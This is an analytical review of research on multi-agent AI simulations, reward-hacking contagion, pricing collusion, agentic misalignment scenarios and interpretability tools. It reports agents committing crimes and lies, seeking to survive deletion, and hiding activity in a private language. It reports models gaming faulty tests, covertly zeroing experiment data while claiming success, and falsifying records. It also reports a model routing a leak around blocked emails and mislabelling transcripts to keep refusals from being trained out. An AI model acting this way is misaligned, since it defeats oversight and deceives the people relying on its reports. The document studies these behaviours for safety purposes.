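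The Claude figure comes from three acts by one agent, Kade. Flora, which ran on Gemini, had burned down Kade's home and the library twice each. Kade then threatened Flora and stole from it twice. In the all-Claude world, Kade had committed no crimes in 1,826 actions. In the mixed world, it committed three in 4,122. At that rate, an agent would have about a 26% chance of committing no crimes in 1,826 independent actions, so the counts alone are weak evidence that Kade changed. The transcript is more persuasive because it records what provoked the threat and the thefts, and no agent in the Claude world faced an arsonist.

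Grok's drop is much larger, but the two groups of Grok agents had different roles. All ten characters ran on Grok in the Grok world, while only three did in the mixed world: a scientist, an intelligence specialist and a designer of new capabilities. Anchor, whose role description calls for physical confrontations, ran on Gemini there. Akkil and colleagues argue that the model matters more than the role, because Kade's crime rate was 3.6% on Grok and 0.07% on Claude. But the other agents in Kade's world changed along with the model. A fairer test of the other agents' effect would compare the same three Grok characters in both worlds.

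Akkil told Shaastra that an agent that receives a hug tends to hug others within the next hour, and that crime also spreads from agent to agent. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in the emails of competing vending businesses. In both cases, the agents might instead be reacting to the same event. Telling these explanations apart requires experiments that randomise what each agent encounters.

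The mixed world's crime total rose quickly, then levelled off when seven of the ten agents died, according to Emergence AI's own summary. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint, but the deaths are a simpler explanation. Flora and another Gemini agent, Mira, had committed 91% of the crimes in the breakdown by agent, and Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal.

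### What a longer run adds

The best evidence for running a simulation for weeks comes from the Claude world. The classifier flagged nothing there in the first nine days, so a one-week test would have missed all 29 actions it flagged later. Eleven of those were part of experiments in which the agents agreed to spread false claims and measure the reaction, and the other 18 were the confirmed lies.

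In long runs, agents can also start projects and form alliances that no researcher planned. The Claude agents passed twelve measures on the first day, including a tax on inactivity, and added 32 articles to their constitution by the end of the run. In the mixed world, the two Claude agents built on each other's research in a series of posts, and one published predictions with probabilities.

Some of the crime happened too early to be explained by the length of the simulation. In the Grok world, the first punch came within hours of the start, and five agents had broken the rules by the end of the first day. The researchers, however, attribute the crime to the long period in which the agents could develop distinct traits, according to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*.

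Akkil and colleagues also suggest that the first week could be used to predict how a world will end, though they noticed this after the runs and made no forecasts. Their classifier's daily totals allow a rough check. After seven days it had flagged 249 violations in the Gemini world and 127 in the mixed world. At that pace, the totals on the last logged day would have been about 605 and 308, but they were 1,018 and 600. A forecast made this way would have ranked the two worlds correctly but underestimated both totals by 40–50%.

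### How many times each world ran

Hyland-Wood and colleagues criticise the study for running only one world per model. Akkil and colleagues report that they ran each configuration several times and that the overall outcome was consistent, although the numbers varied. They don't say how many times they ran each one, and they present and release logs for one representative run of each configuration. They also say the results don't support statistical claims about which model is better.

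The logs of one run can't show how much luck contributed to the outcome. Hyland-Wood and colleagues asked Emergence AI for the simulator on October 30, 2026, and had received no answer when they completed their paper a month later. They used the released prompts and logs to build a smaller version with ten agents and 39 tools, and each run lasted two or three simulated days. All the agents used a newer Grok model because the original was no longer available.

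In three runs under rules close to the original ones, the number of crimes ranged from 0 to 33 and the number of survivors from two to seven. The number of crimes varied more in a later condition, where agents could report crimes and gained more from committing them. Five runs of that condition, all with the same rules, produced 2, 13, 33, 89 and 123 crimes.

The researchers had adjusted their world in pilot runs until it became violent like the original, so the violence doesn't independently confirm Emergence AI's result. The variation between runs is more informative, since they had no reason to tune for it. This variation may be smaller in a 15-day run if good and bad days average out, or larger if early fights lead to later ones. Either way, the difference between Claude's zero and Gemini's 683 is probably real, while the order of the Grok and mixed worlds could easily change in another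 run.

Even a record with no crimes offers limited reassurance, because each world of interacting agents counts as only one run. If Emergence AI ran the Claude world five times and never saw a crime, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance of at least one crime in another run would still be 45%.

### Roles and tools that invite violence

The paper labels Anchor a "conflict mediator", but the description in Anchor's prompt instructs it to "manufacture productive conflict" and lists physical confrontations among the ways to do so. The intelligence specialist's description includes "Take what you can". These are instructions to play a character, and some of the crimes follow from them fairly directly.

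In the version by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, Anchor committed 827 of 917 crimes (90%) in one study and 233 of 272 (86%) in another. Crime in the original Grok world seems to have been less concentrated, since five agents took part on the first day. Still, a crime rate attributed to Grok can depend heavily on one paragraph of one character's prompt.

The general instructions have a similar effect. Agents need to maintain an influence score, and the prompt lists punching and intimidating others among the ways to raise it, alongside hugging and writing good blog posts. It then adds that physical violence is criminal. The arson tool's description calls arson an extreme criminal act, but also includes what reads like a direction to an actor: "use it only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". Agents could report crimes at the police station, but nothing happened to the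 offender.

Akkil and colleagues included these tools to create moral dilemmas. Satya Nitta, the company's chief executive, told Verdict that agents given clear rules broke them in several cases. The rules against violence and theft were clear enough, but they came with suggestions for breaking them. The published prompt and the constitution's five original articles contain no rule against lying.

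The prompts can't explain why the worlds differed, because the Claude agents received the same prompts and committed no crimes. Grok and Gemini may be more willing than Claude to cause harm, or they may be more willing to play a violent character in what looks like a game. Hyland-Wood and colleagues interpret their own results the second way, describing the crimes as moves in a game. If they are right, the crime rate would be little evidence of how a purchasing agent would behave, because that agent has no character to play and may treat a real payment differently from a simulated one.

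Rerunning the worlds with neutral roles and plainer tool descriptions would help separate these explanations. Hyland-Wood and colleagues tried a related change by removing the effects of influence, so that crime no longer brought that reward. Crimes fell in three of six pairs of runs and rose in the other three. In their world, the character descriptions seem to have mattered more than the incentive, but six pairs are too few to rule out a modest effect of the incentive.

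### The second edition and its staged shocks

Emergence AI announced a second edition in September 2026. *AI模拟实验现失控行为*, 杨's article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes seven identical worlds that ran for 16 days on different models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. This time the researchers staged unexpected events, such as phishing attacks and disinformation campaigns.

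In one scenario, agents accepted false information from other agents without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. The researchers also reported that agents gave in to social pressure, tried to hide their activities and developed a language that human observers found hard to understand. When agents believed people might end the experiment, they looked for ways to survive deletion.

Staging shocks is better than waiting for something to happen, because the researchers know when each shock began and can compare behaviour before and after it. But agents in these towns also change without any shock, as the Claude world's late lies show. To attribute a change to a phishing attack, the researchers would need to compare several worlds that had the attack with several matching worlds that didn't. The article doesn't mention any matching worlds. The private language, if confirmed, would be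 a problem for behavioural observation itself, which relies largely on reading what agents write.

### The builder's interest

杨 describes Emergence AI as a startup that helps small businesses build AI applications. The company's event listing, *Agentic Transformation*, promotes its product as a way for businesses to build "governed, auditable" agents. The company's summary of Emergence World concludes that future AI systems need formally verified safety architectures. Because Emergence AI sells controlled agents, it benefits when uncontrolled ones look dangerous.

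This is a reason to check the study's design and its headlines. The released prompts and logs make some of that possible, and several of the problems above were found through them. Hyland-Wood and colleagues have a similar interest, because two of them designed the agent-control protocol that their paper tests. Their conclusions about it need more caution than their figures for how much identical runs differ.

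### Checking simulated societies against real ones

Several companies now use simulated societies to predict how people will react to a policy or an advertisement. One of them, Simile, was founded by the researchers behind Smallville. James He, who co-founded another company, Artificial Societies, told Shaastra that language models learn from the internet, where people interact differently than they do in person. His company therefore models trends across a group instead of relying on individual conversations between agents. He also said that some populations have not been modelled and that long projections are difficult because opinions change over time.

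Those predictions are about people, so surveys and sales can test them. Emergence World is about AI agents, so the relevant comparison is with agents doing real work. Akkil and colleagues do not make that comparison, but AI Village, run by the non-profit AI Digest, could provide data for one. Its 15 agents share a chat and use the real internet, and by June 2026 it had been running for 435 days, four hours a day. Adam Binksmith, a co-founder of AI Digest, compares it to an ecosystem that an anthropologist can study. Its agents affect the outside world, but it isn't a controlled experiment.

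Anthropic's Project Deal came closer to ordinary commerce. Hyland-Wood and colleagues report that Claude agents bought and sold real goods for 69 employees over a week and closed 186 deals. People with stronger models got better results, and those with weaker ones didn't notice. Researchers could test a simulated market that used the same models and goods by checking whether it predicted this difference in results.

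A similar check for Emergence World would run the same models in the town and in a real workplace, count the same behaviour in both, and see whether the models rank in the same order. The audited lies would be easier to compare with real use than the crime totals that most of the press coverage reported. An agent using office software can also make false claims about a balance or announce that a failed proposal has passed, whereas punches and arson have no counterpart there.

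## Controlled experiments on interacting agents

Researchers can't tell from the logs of Emergence World why Grok agents committed fewer crimes when they lived among agents running on other models, because their neighbours and their roles changed together. In a controlled experiment, researchers change one factor, keep everything else the same and repeat the run many times. If they also decide at random which agents get the change, any difference too large to be chance must come from that change.

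Random assignment matters most for testing whether agents influence one another. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, by the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes a real incident in which OpenAI agents shared exploits on a message board. An agent probably wouldn't have found the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so the board may have spread cheating or may only have gathered agents that would have cheated anyway. A researcher can distinguish these explanations by randomly choosing which agents see a cheat.

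### Cheating on a faulty test

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 controlled experiments on interacting agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid preregistered all 17 experiments by fixing the design, sample size, main outcome and predicted results in writing before each one, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards.

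Each agent received a programming problem and a file of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and told the agent to write ABORT and explain if it couldn't finish. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or by reporting the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. In most experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' code, where software marked each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't.

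The experiments used 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it played. About 80% ran on gpt-5.6-luna. Four other OpenAI models and Claude Opus 5.5 appeared only in the last three experiments.

Working alone, gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time. In teams of 4 and 16, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the shared record was still empty. The difference came from a sentence in the team instructions explaining that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, though an observer might have concluded that being in a team encourages cheating. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the team instructions, 4 of 68 agents in teams did.

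Once an accepted cheat appeared in a team's record, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of agents whose record held only honest work. These figures come from live teams, where Vaid didn't choose which agents saw a cheat. Some problems probably tempt agents to cheat more than others, and a team working on one of those would produce more cheats and have more agents willing to copy them.

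Planted records give a fairer comparison. With one accepted cheat in the record instead of none, gpt-5.6-luna's cheating rate rose from 44% to 96%, gpt-4.1's from 9% to 86% and gpt-5.6-terra's from 17% to 58%. The effect is still very large, but gpt-5.6-luna started at 44% rather than the 4% seen in live teams with clean records, which suggests that those teams mostly had less tempting problems. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

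### Why a low rate alone doesn't fix the rate in a group

Take two invented models, P and Q, that each cheat 2% of the time when working alone. After seeing an accepted cheat, P cheats 90% of the time and Q 5%. Sixteen agents work alone, and then sixteen more read the record they left. The chance that the record contains at least one cheat is 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or about 28%. The expected rate of cheating in the second group is:

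P: 0.28 × 0.90 + 0.72 × 0.02 ≈ 26%

Q: 0.28 × 0.05 + 0.72 × 0.02 ≈ 3%

A test of single agents would give both models the same score. Group size also matters, since P's rate rises to about 78% with 100 agents in each group. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports a related result from a simple coordination game. Interaction could strengthen the models' individual biases, override them or create new ones, and the effect didn't change steadily with group size.

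### Rejecting the cheat and warning the team

Most agents copied a cheat even when the record marked it as rejected, though the label did affect how often they copied. The odds that an agent copied a cheat were 22 times as high when the record marked it as accepted as when the record marked it as rejected, showed that the acceptance had been reversed, or gave no label. When the record included a line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them (34%) still cheated.

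Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may treat acceptance as permission, which is consistent with some agents cheating after they read the acceptance sentence, even though they had no cheat to copy. A cheat also shows agents how to pass the test, whether or not someone has rejected it. Both probably contribute. Vaid also trained a probe for permission on the activations of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B. On a scale where 1 means the model had been told that cheating was allowed, an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and an unlabelled one 0.35, but the confidence intervals overlap.

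Warnings worked best before the cheat had been accepted. After an honest agent named the faulty test in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if it was already labelled as accepted in the record. An honest agent's ABORT note in the record made almost no difference.

Cheating carried over to a new problem within the same conversation. With an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so clearing the conversation removed most of the effect.

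### Networks of 256 agents

The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents, and each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. Every network contained one planted agent that cheated in every round and 64 planted agents that submitted honest code. No submission carried a label. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

On one of the two programming problems, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Warnings from the honest agents kept it to 12%. On the other problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Whether the cheat spread seems to have depended on the problem, and two problems are too few to say which outcome is typical. Seeing honest teammates fail also influenced agents. In a separate experiment, 14% cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test,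 while none did when the record was empty.

The finding that cheating spreads is more secure than the ranking of models. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained open models to cheat and found that even small ones led stronger commercial models to cheat. According to Vaid, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did in their study. Vaid tested a later Claude model on different tasks, so both results can be right, but neither supports a general claim about one developer's models.

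### Two pricing agents that can't communicate

Experiments on prices look for influence where agents exchange no messages at all. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents each set one firm's price for 300 periods. Each unit cost 1, and the first firm's sales were:

q₁ = 100 · e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

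The competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. If both firms charge 1.92, each earns about 34 per period. If one firm cuts its price to 1.60, it earns about 41 in that period, while its rival's earnings drop to about 17. High prices last only if neither agent undercuts the other. The agents saw both firms' prices and their own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, plus notes they had written to themselves, but they never saw the formula.

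Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions in 21 runs each. Both told the agent to maximise long-run profit, and neither mentioned collusion. One added that pricing below a competitor usually sells more, and the other warned against actions that undermine profitability. Prices ended above the competitive level with both sets. With the reminder about undercutting, prices averaged 1.69 and the profit gain was about 0.55 on the scale where 1 is full collusion. With the warning about profitability, prices were higher still and profits came close to the monopoly level.

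To find out why, Fish and colleagues used resampling, which means rerunning a model from a chosen point in a recorded run, often after editing the record. When they replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, its next price averaged 0.039 higher than in the original run. When the new sentence recommended undercutting, the price averaged 0.038 lower. Both edits also erased the agent's other notes, but that can't explain shifts in opposite directions. The effect is small, about 5% of the monopoly markup, so concern about a price war is only one of the causes.

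In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that had produced the higher prices. The average price was 1.79 and the profit gain about 0.43, so pricing was still collusive, but less so than in the original experiment two years earlier.

### What changes the price result

Later experiments altered the market around the agents. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, two DeepSeek-R1 agents told to value long-run profit priced 22% above the competitive level. The figure fell to 10% when one of them was short-sighted and to 7% when one had less data on its rival's past prices, but it barely changed when a larger model was paired with a smaller one (21%). By contrast, when Fish and colleagues told both agents to prefer earlier profits, the average price stayed at 1.69. The two studies used different wording and models, so Fish and colleagues'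 agents may not have treated the instruction as a reason to compete.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) put cheap models from four developers into markets with four firms and ran each combination 20 times. When all four firms used the same model, Claude agents captured 79% of the extra profit available from collusion, Gemini agents 72% and DeepSeek agents 24%. Mixing models didn't reduce collusion in general. Adding Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, made markets more collusive than single-model markets of the same models, and adding Claude made them less collusive. Forecasting collusion would require knowing which models the rivals use.

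How a firm connects its model to the market can affect prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) compared two arrangements. Agents that set one price every period, after reading the raw history of rivals' prices, kept prices high. Agents that read a summary and chose a set of price probabilities every 25 periods moved towards competition when they faced copies of themselves. The second arrangement is cheaper to run, so a company might choose it for reasons unrelated to collusion. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes an auction experiment in which sellers colluded much more when they could message each other and less under regulatory oversight.

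### One model among simulated colleagues

Live agents may never produce the situation a researcher wants to study, so another design tests one model and has a second model play everyone else. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a study with Anthropic. An AI auditor called Petri followed a written scenario, playing the tested model's colleagues and supplying the results of the model's actions.

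In one scenario, the model worked at an AI company, where its manager had overruled its objection to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to report on itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro then replaced the experiment's data with zeros and reported a successful run. In another scenario, a founder closing his start-up asked the model to hide from investors a $35,000 payment to himself, and many models altered the company's records.

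In a third scenario, an assistant discovered that its company's public safety claim was probably false. The script barred the simulated colleagues from suggesting a leak. After managers told Claude Opus 4.5 to drop the matter and the software blocked its emails to outsiders, it gave a junior employee the evidence and drafted her post to researchers at other companies. Lynch and colleagues could not reliably score such coaching automatically, so they counted only cases where the model itself disclosed confidential information.

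They ran each scenario 20 times per model, and GPT-5.5 classified the transcripts.

| Model | Covert sabotage | Altered records | Leaked information itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 17 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 17 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | not tested | 13 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
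| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The models rank differently in each column, so no single "misalignment" score would predict all three. The sabotage column also excludes interventions that the model admitted to, which were common. Claude Opus 4.6 openly blocked or changed the experiment in 13 of 20 runs.

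The fourth scenario allowed the clearest causal test because it needed only one reply. Models had to label 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an order on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt added that such labels would be used to train refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of calls. When the prompt attached the same consequence to the "compliant" label, the error rate was 3.3%. The transcripts hadn't changed, so the stated consequence must have caused the difference. Models from other developers gave the wrong label in at most 14.4% of calls under the first prompt, though the researchers had picked refusals that Claude models tend to care about.

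Many of these experiments rely on AI judges, and this result also affects how far those judges can be trusted. When Petri itself had to label the model it had just audited, under the same threat of retraining, its label was wrong in all ten runs with Opus 4.6 as the auditor and in none with GPT-5.4.

### Searching for failures and estimating rates

Lynch and colleagues wrote many scenarios, looked for striking failures, and revised the promising scenarios against particular models. This is a good way to learn that a failure can happen, but it can't show how often the failure happens in use, because the scenarios were selected for producing failures rather than sampled from real work.

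Suppose a team writes 50 equally realistic scenarios, and a model commits sabotage in 55% of runs of one scenario and never in the other 49. If the team publishes only that one, the 55% figure is accurate for that scenario, but the average across all 50 is 1.1%. Even that average reflects the sabotage rate in deployment only if the model's real work resembles the 50 scenarios.

Comparisons between models are also less reliable, since a model may look safe because nobody tuned a scenario to it. The researchers developed the sabotage scenario largely against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. That may have inflated Gemini's score of 11 out of 20, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 4.5 had no covert cases. A score of 0 out of 20 isn't strong evidence of safety either, as the true rate in that scenario could still be 14%. Small revisions to a scenario can also affect results.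 Opus 4.5 leaked more often in earlier versions of the whistleblowing script, where the human colleague was more active.

To estimate a rate, researchers would have to fix the scenarios before seeing any results and choose them in proportion to how often similar situations arise. Lynch and colleagues call for fixed, shared scenarios as the next step, which would make comparisons between models fairer. The proportions would still have to come from deployment data.

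### Cooperation or incompetence

Good behaviour in a simulation can also be misleading. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Tilli argues that an agent may appear cooperative only because it is bad at pursuing its own goals. A more capable successor to an agent with this "strategic incompetence" might defect. Tilli adds that classic games are too simple, that models' training data probably includes descriptions of them, that small changes in wording alter the results, and that a model may recognise the game as a test.

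The same problem arose in Lee's pricing markets, where the GPT agents' prices drifted above the monopoly level and never settled. The agents captured none of the profit from collusion, which could be mistaken for healthy competition. Fish and colleagues guarded against this by first making each model run a monopoly. Only GPT-4 found the best price in all three runs, so they used it for the main experiment.

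There is some evidence that models cooperate less when they reason more. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) uses a game in which four players can each contribute to a pot that is doubled and split equally, so a player gets back only half of its own contribution. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials and the reasoning model o1 in 20. When GPT-4o had to work through 15 reasoning steps before choosing, its rate fell to 33%. This is better evidence because the model stayed the same. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet still contributed in 93 of 100 trials with extended thinking, so more reasoning doesn't always reduce cooperation.

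*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tests whether agents fail to cooperate because they are unwilling or unable. Ten agents needed information that others held, could share what they had without penalty, and were told to maximise the group's revenue. Groups of o3 agents completed 17% as many tasks as they would have with perfect play. When software answered every request automatically, they reached 95%, so they knew how to ask for information and finish tasks. When software made the requests and the agents only had to answer, they reached 15%. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3 was withholding information.

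The separation isn't perfect. Groups of o3-mini agents managed 50% unaided and answered about 95% of requests, but fell to 17% when software made the requests instead. Automating the requests must have changed the agents' behaviour, perhaps by flooding them with messages.

Tilli proposes measuring properties of agents instead of treating whole games as the test. Researchers would first establish how a property, such as keeping promises, spite or skill at predicting others, affects what happens when agents interact. They would then use many different tasks to measure how strongly a given agent has that property. Simulations would still be useful for checking predictions based on the properties.

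This would make results easier to interpret, and it deals directly with the incompetence problem, because strategic skill is one of the properties to measure. But a property can also depend on which other agents an agent interacts with, as Tilli acknowledges. Vaid measured a single-agent cheating rate, which predicted behaviour in teams badly. An agent's response to an accepted cheat was more useful, but Vaid could only measure it by showing the agent one.

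### When a causal result carries over to deployment

An effect found in a simulation should appear in deployment if the deployed system contains the same cause and the other conditions the effect depended on. For Vaid's result, those include a shared record, a check that accepts bad work, and a model that will copy that work. If a company's agents never see one another's submissions, bad work is unlikely to spread between them in this way.

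The cause can arise without a researcher planting it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a research system that automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library. One agent found a flaw in the checker, and others looking for good techniques came across fraudulent proofs. This case supports Vaid's account of how cheating spreads, but not the 94% figure.

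A large effect can add little to the overall rate if its cause is rare. In Vaid's planted records, one accepted cheat raised gpt-5.6-luna's rate by 52 percentage points. If only one real record in 1,000 contained such a cheat (an invented figure), the effect would add about 0.05 points to the overall rate. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and says that how often one occurs in deployment is an open question.

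Experimental results are more likely to hold in real use if researchers vary the conditions that will differ there and check that the effect remains. Collusive pricing persisted with a newer model and with noisy demand, but not with the summarised history that Bichler and colleagues tested. Such changes usually affect the size of an effect more than its direction.

There is some field evidence on pricing, though it concerns older software. Lee cites work by Assad and colleagues on German petrol stations, where margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing algorithms but not when only one did. This fits the finding in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that pairing a language model with an older algorithm stopped sustained coordination. That paper found no comparable public data on language-model agents, because companies had only recently begun to let them set prices.

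## Analysing one model from the inside

Vaid's experiments showed that an accepted cheat leads other agents to cheat, but they revealed little about the steps inside a model between reading the cheat and copying it. Researchers use mechanistic analysis to look for those steps, usually in one model at a time. To help predict behaviour in deployment, an analyst has to go beyond explaining existing runs and predict what the model will do on new inputs, more accurately than someone who has only read the text.

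### Training a linear probe

Suppose researchers want to know whether a web agent is about to click a button that isn't on the page. They run the agent on many pages and save its activations h at one layer just before each action. They label a case y = 1 if the agent then invented a button and y = 0 if it chose a real one. A linear probe turns the activations into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

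Here w contains one weight for each number in h, w·h is the sum of each number times its weight, and b is a constant. If h were just the two numbers 2 and −1, with weights 1.5 and 0.5 and b = −1, then w·h + b would be 1.5 and the probe would put the chance of an invented button at 82%. Training adjusts w and b to minimise the total loss over all the cases:

L = −Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

In the example, the loss is 0.20 if the agent invented the button and 1.70 if it didn't, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

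Real activations contain thousands of numbers, and a probe with thousands of weights can memorise its training cases. The probe is therefore successful only if it predicts correctly on tasks and websites that weren't in the training data. It should also keep working under changes that are likely in deployment, such as a different prompt layout, and it should beat a classifier given the same prompt as text.

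In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that probes, and even causal analyses, can likewise give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. It is therefore also useful to compare a trained model with a random network. If a probe works almost as well on the random network, its success is weak evidence about what the trained model has learned.

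### Finding features with a sparse autoencoder

A probe can only look for a property that researchers have thought of and labelled. A sparse autoencoder finds features without labels. It is a small network that describes each activation as a combination of a few directions from a long list, then tries to rebuild the activation from that description:

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

The numbers in f are the strengths of the features, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and each column of W₂ is one feature's direction. Training minimises

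‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fⱼ

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features at once, with λ setting the balance.

Researchers then read the passages where a feature is strongest and label it, for example as "AI regulation". They can test the label on new text. If the label is right, the feature should activate on a bill about AI and stay inactive on a bill about fishing. This tests only whether the label predicts when the feature activates. To test whether the feature predicts behaviour, researchers would have to say beforehand what the model does when the feature is active, such as criticising the bill, and check that it does this less often when the feature is inactive.

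Barez and colleagues list several problems with these features. Some never activate, some duplicate others, and retraining the autoencoder from a different random start can produce a different set.

### Tracing a circuit

A circuit is the set of features and connections that leads from a model's input to a particular output. To find one, analysts often build an attribution graph. For one prompt and one answer, they list the active features and estimate how much a small change in each would have changed the others and the answer.

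Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used such a graph to study an odd result from Claude Opus 4.6. They gave the model an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. In the graph, features for "ends in 91" were active while the model was still reading the question, and they outweighed the feature for the tool's answer. The model had apparently worked out the answer first and relied on that.

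If that is right, the model should report the tool's answer when a sum is too hard to work out in advance. A graph of one prompt can't confirm this. An analyst would have to write down the prediction, give the model new sums of varying difficulty and a rigged tool, and count how often the model ignores the tool's answer.

### Testing a cause by intervening

The links in an attribution graph are estimates, so analysts check them by changing activations directly. In activation patching, they first run a prompt about where the Eiffel Tower is and save the activations. They run the prompt again with "Colosseum" in place of "Eiffel Tower", and the answer changes from Paris to Rome. Then they rerun the Colosseum prompt but copy in the saved activations at one layer and one word. The effect of that location is

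P(Paris | Colosseum prompt, activations copied in) − P(Paris | Colosseum prompt)

A large effect means the location carries information about which landmark the prompt mentions. If the explanation is right, copying activations at the same location should also work for landmarks the analyst hasn't tried, and it should not change unrelated answers. Changing the activations by the same amount in a random direction shouldn't have the same effect.

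Steering, like other interventions, may push the model into a state it would never reach by itself, so it can produce a behaviour without showing how that behaviour normally arises.

### Describing activations in words

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a short description of it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training minimises the average squared error between the original activation h and the reconstruction ĥ. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

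FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which brought the score to 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.6–0.8.

This training doesn't reward a description for being true, or even readable. The two copies could invent a private code, but the researchers found little sign of one. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely lowered the score. False statements are common, however. For example, an NLA given a text about Korean historical records named a source the text never mentioned. Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring words are more often true, so the researchers look for recurring themes and don't rely on single details.

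An NLA helped explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the NLA's descriptions kept mentioning Russian before the prompt reached the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language, and they later found such examples. This is good evidence for the method, because the descriptions led to a claim about the training data that the researchers could check separately.

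They also used edited descriptions to steer the model. In one experiment, the instructions said that even numbers earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. Replacing "reward" with "penalty" in the descriptions and steering along the resulting change made odd answers more common. Steering along a random direction was less effective. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model, so an explanation that is correct for this set-up may predict little about others.

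The computation required is a further limit. An NLA generates about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) for each activation, so applying it at every position becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens, and an agent's run can be much longer.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as whether a user's opinion influenced that model's answer. Activation oracles are hard to test mainly because they may reconstruct the nearby text from the activations and answer from that, as any reader could. In that case, a correct answer adds nothing to behavioural observation.

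In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tried oracles on several safety tasks and found them of little use. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, reports that an oracle couldn't reliably detect when a model had changed its answer to please a user and then justified the change without mentioning the user. On topics that Chinese models censor, the answers mostly reflected the oracle's existing knowledge.

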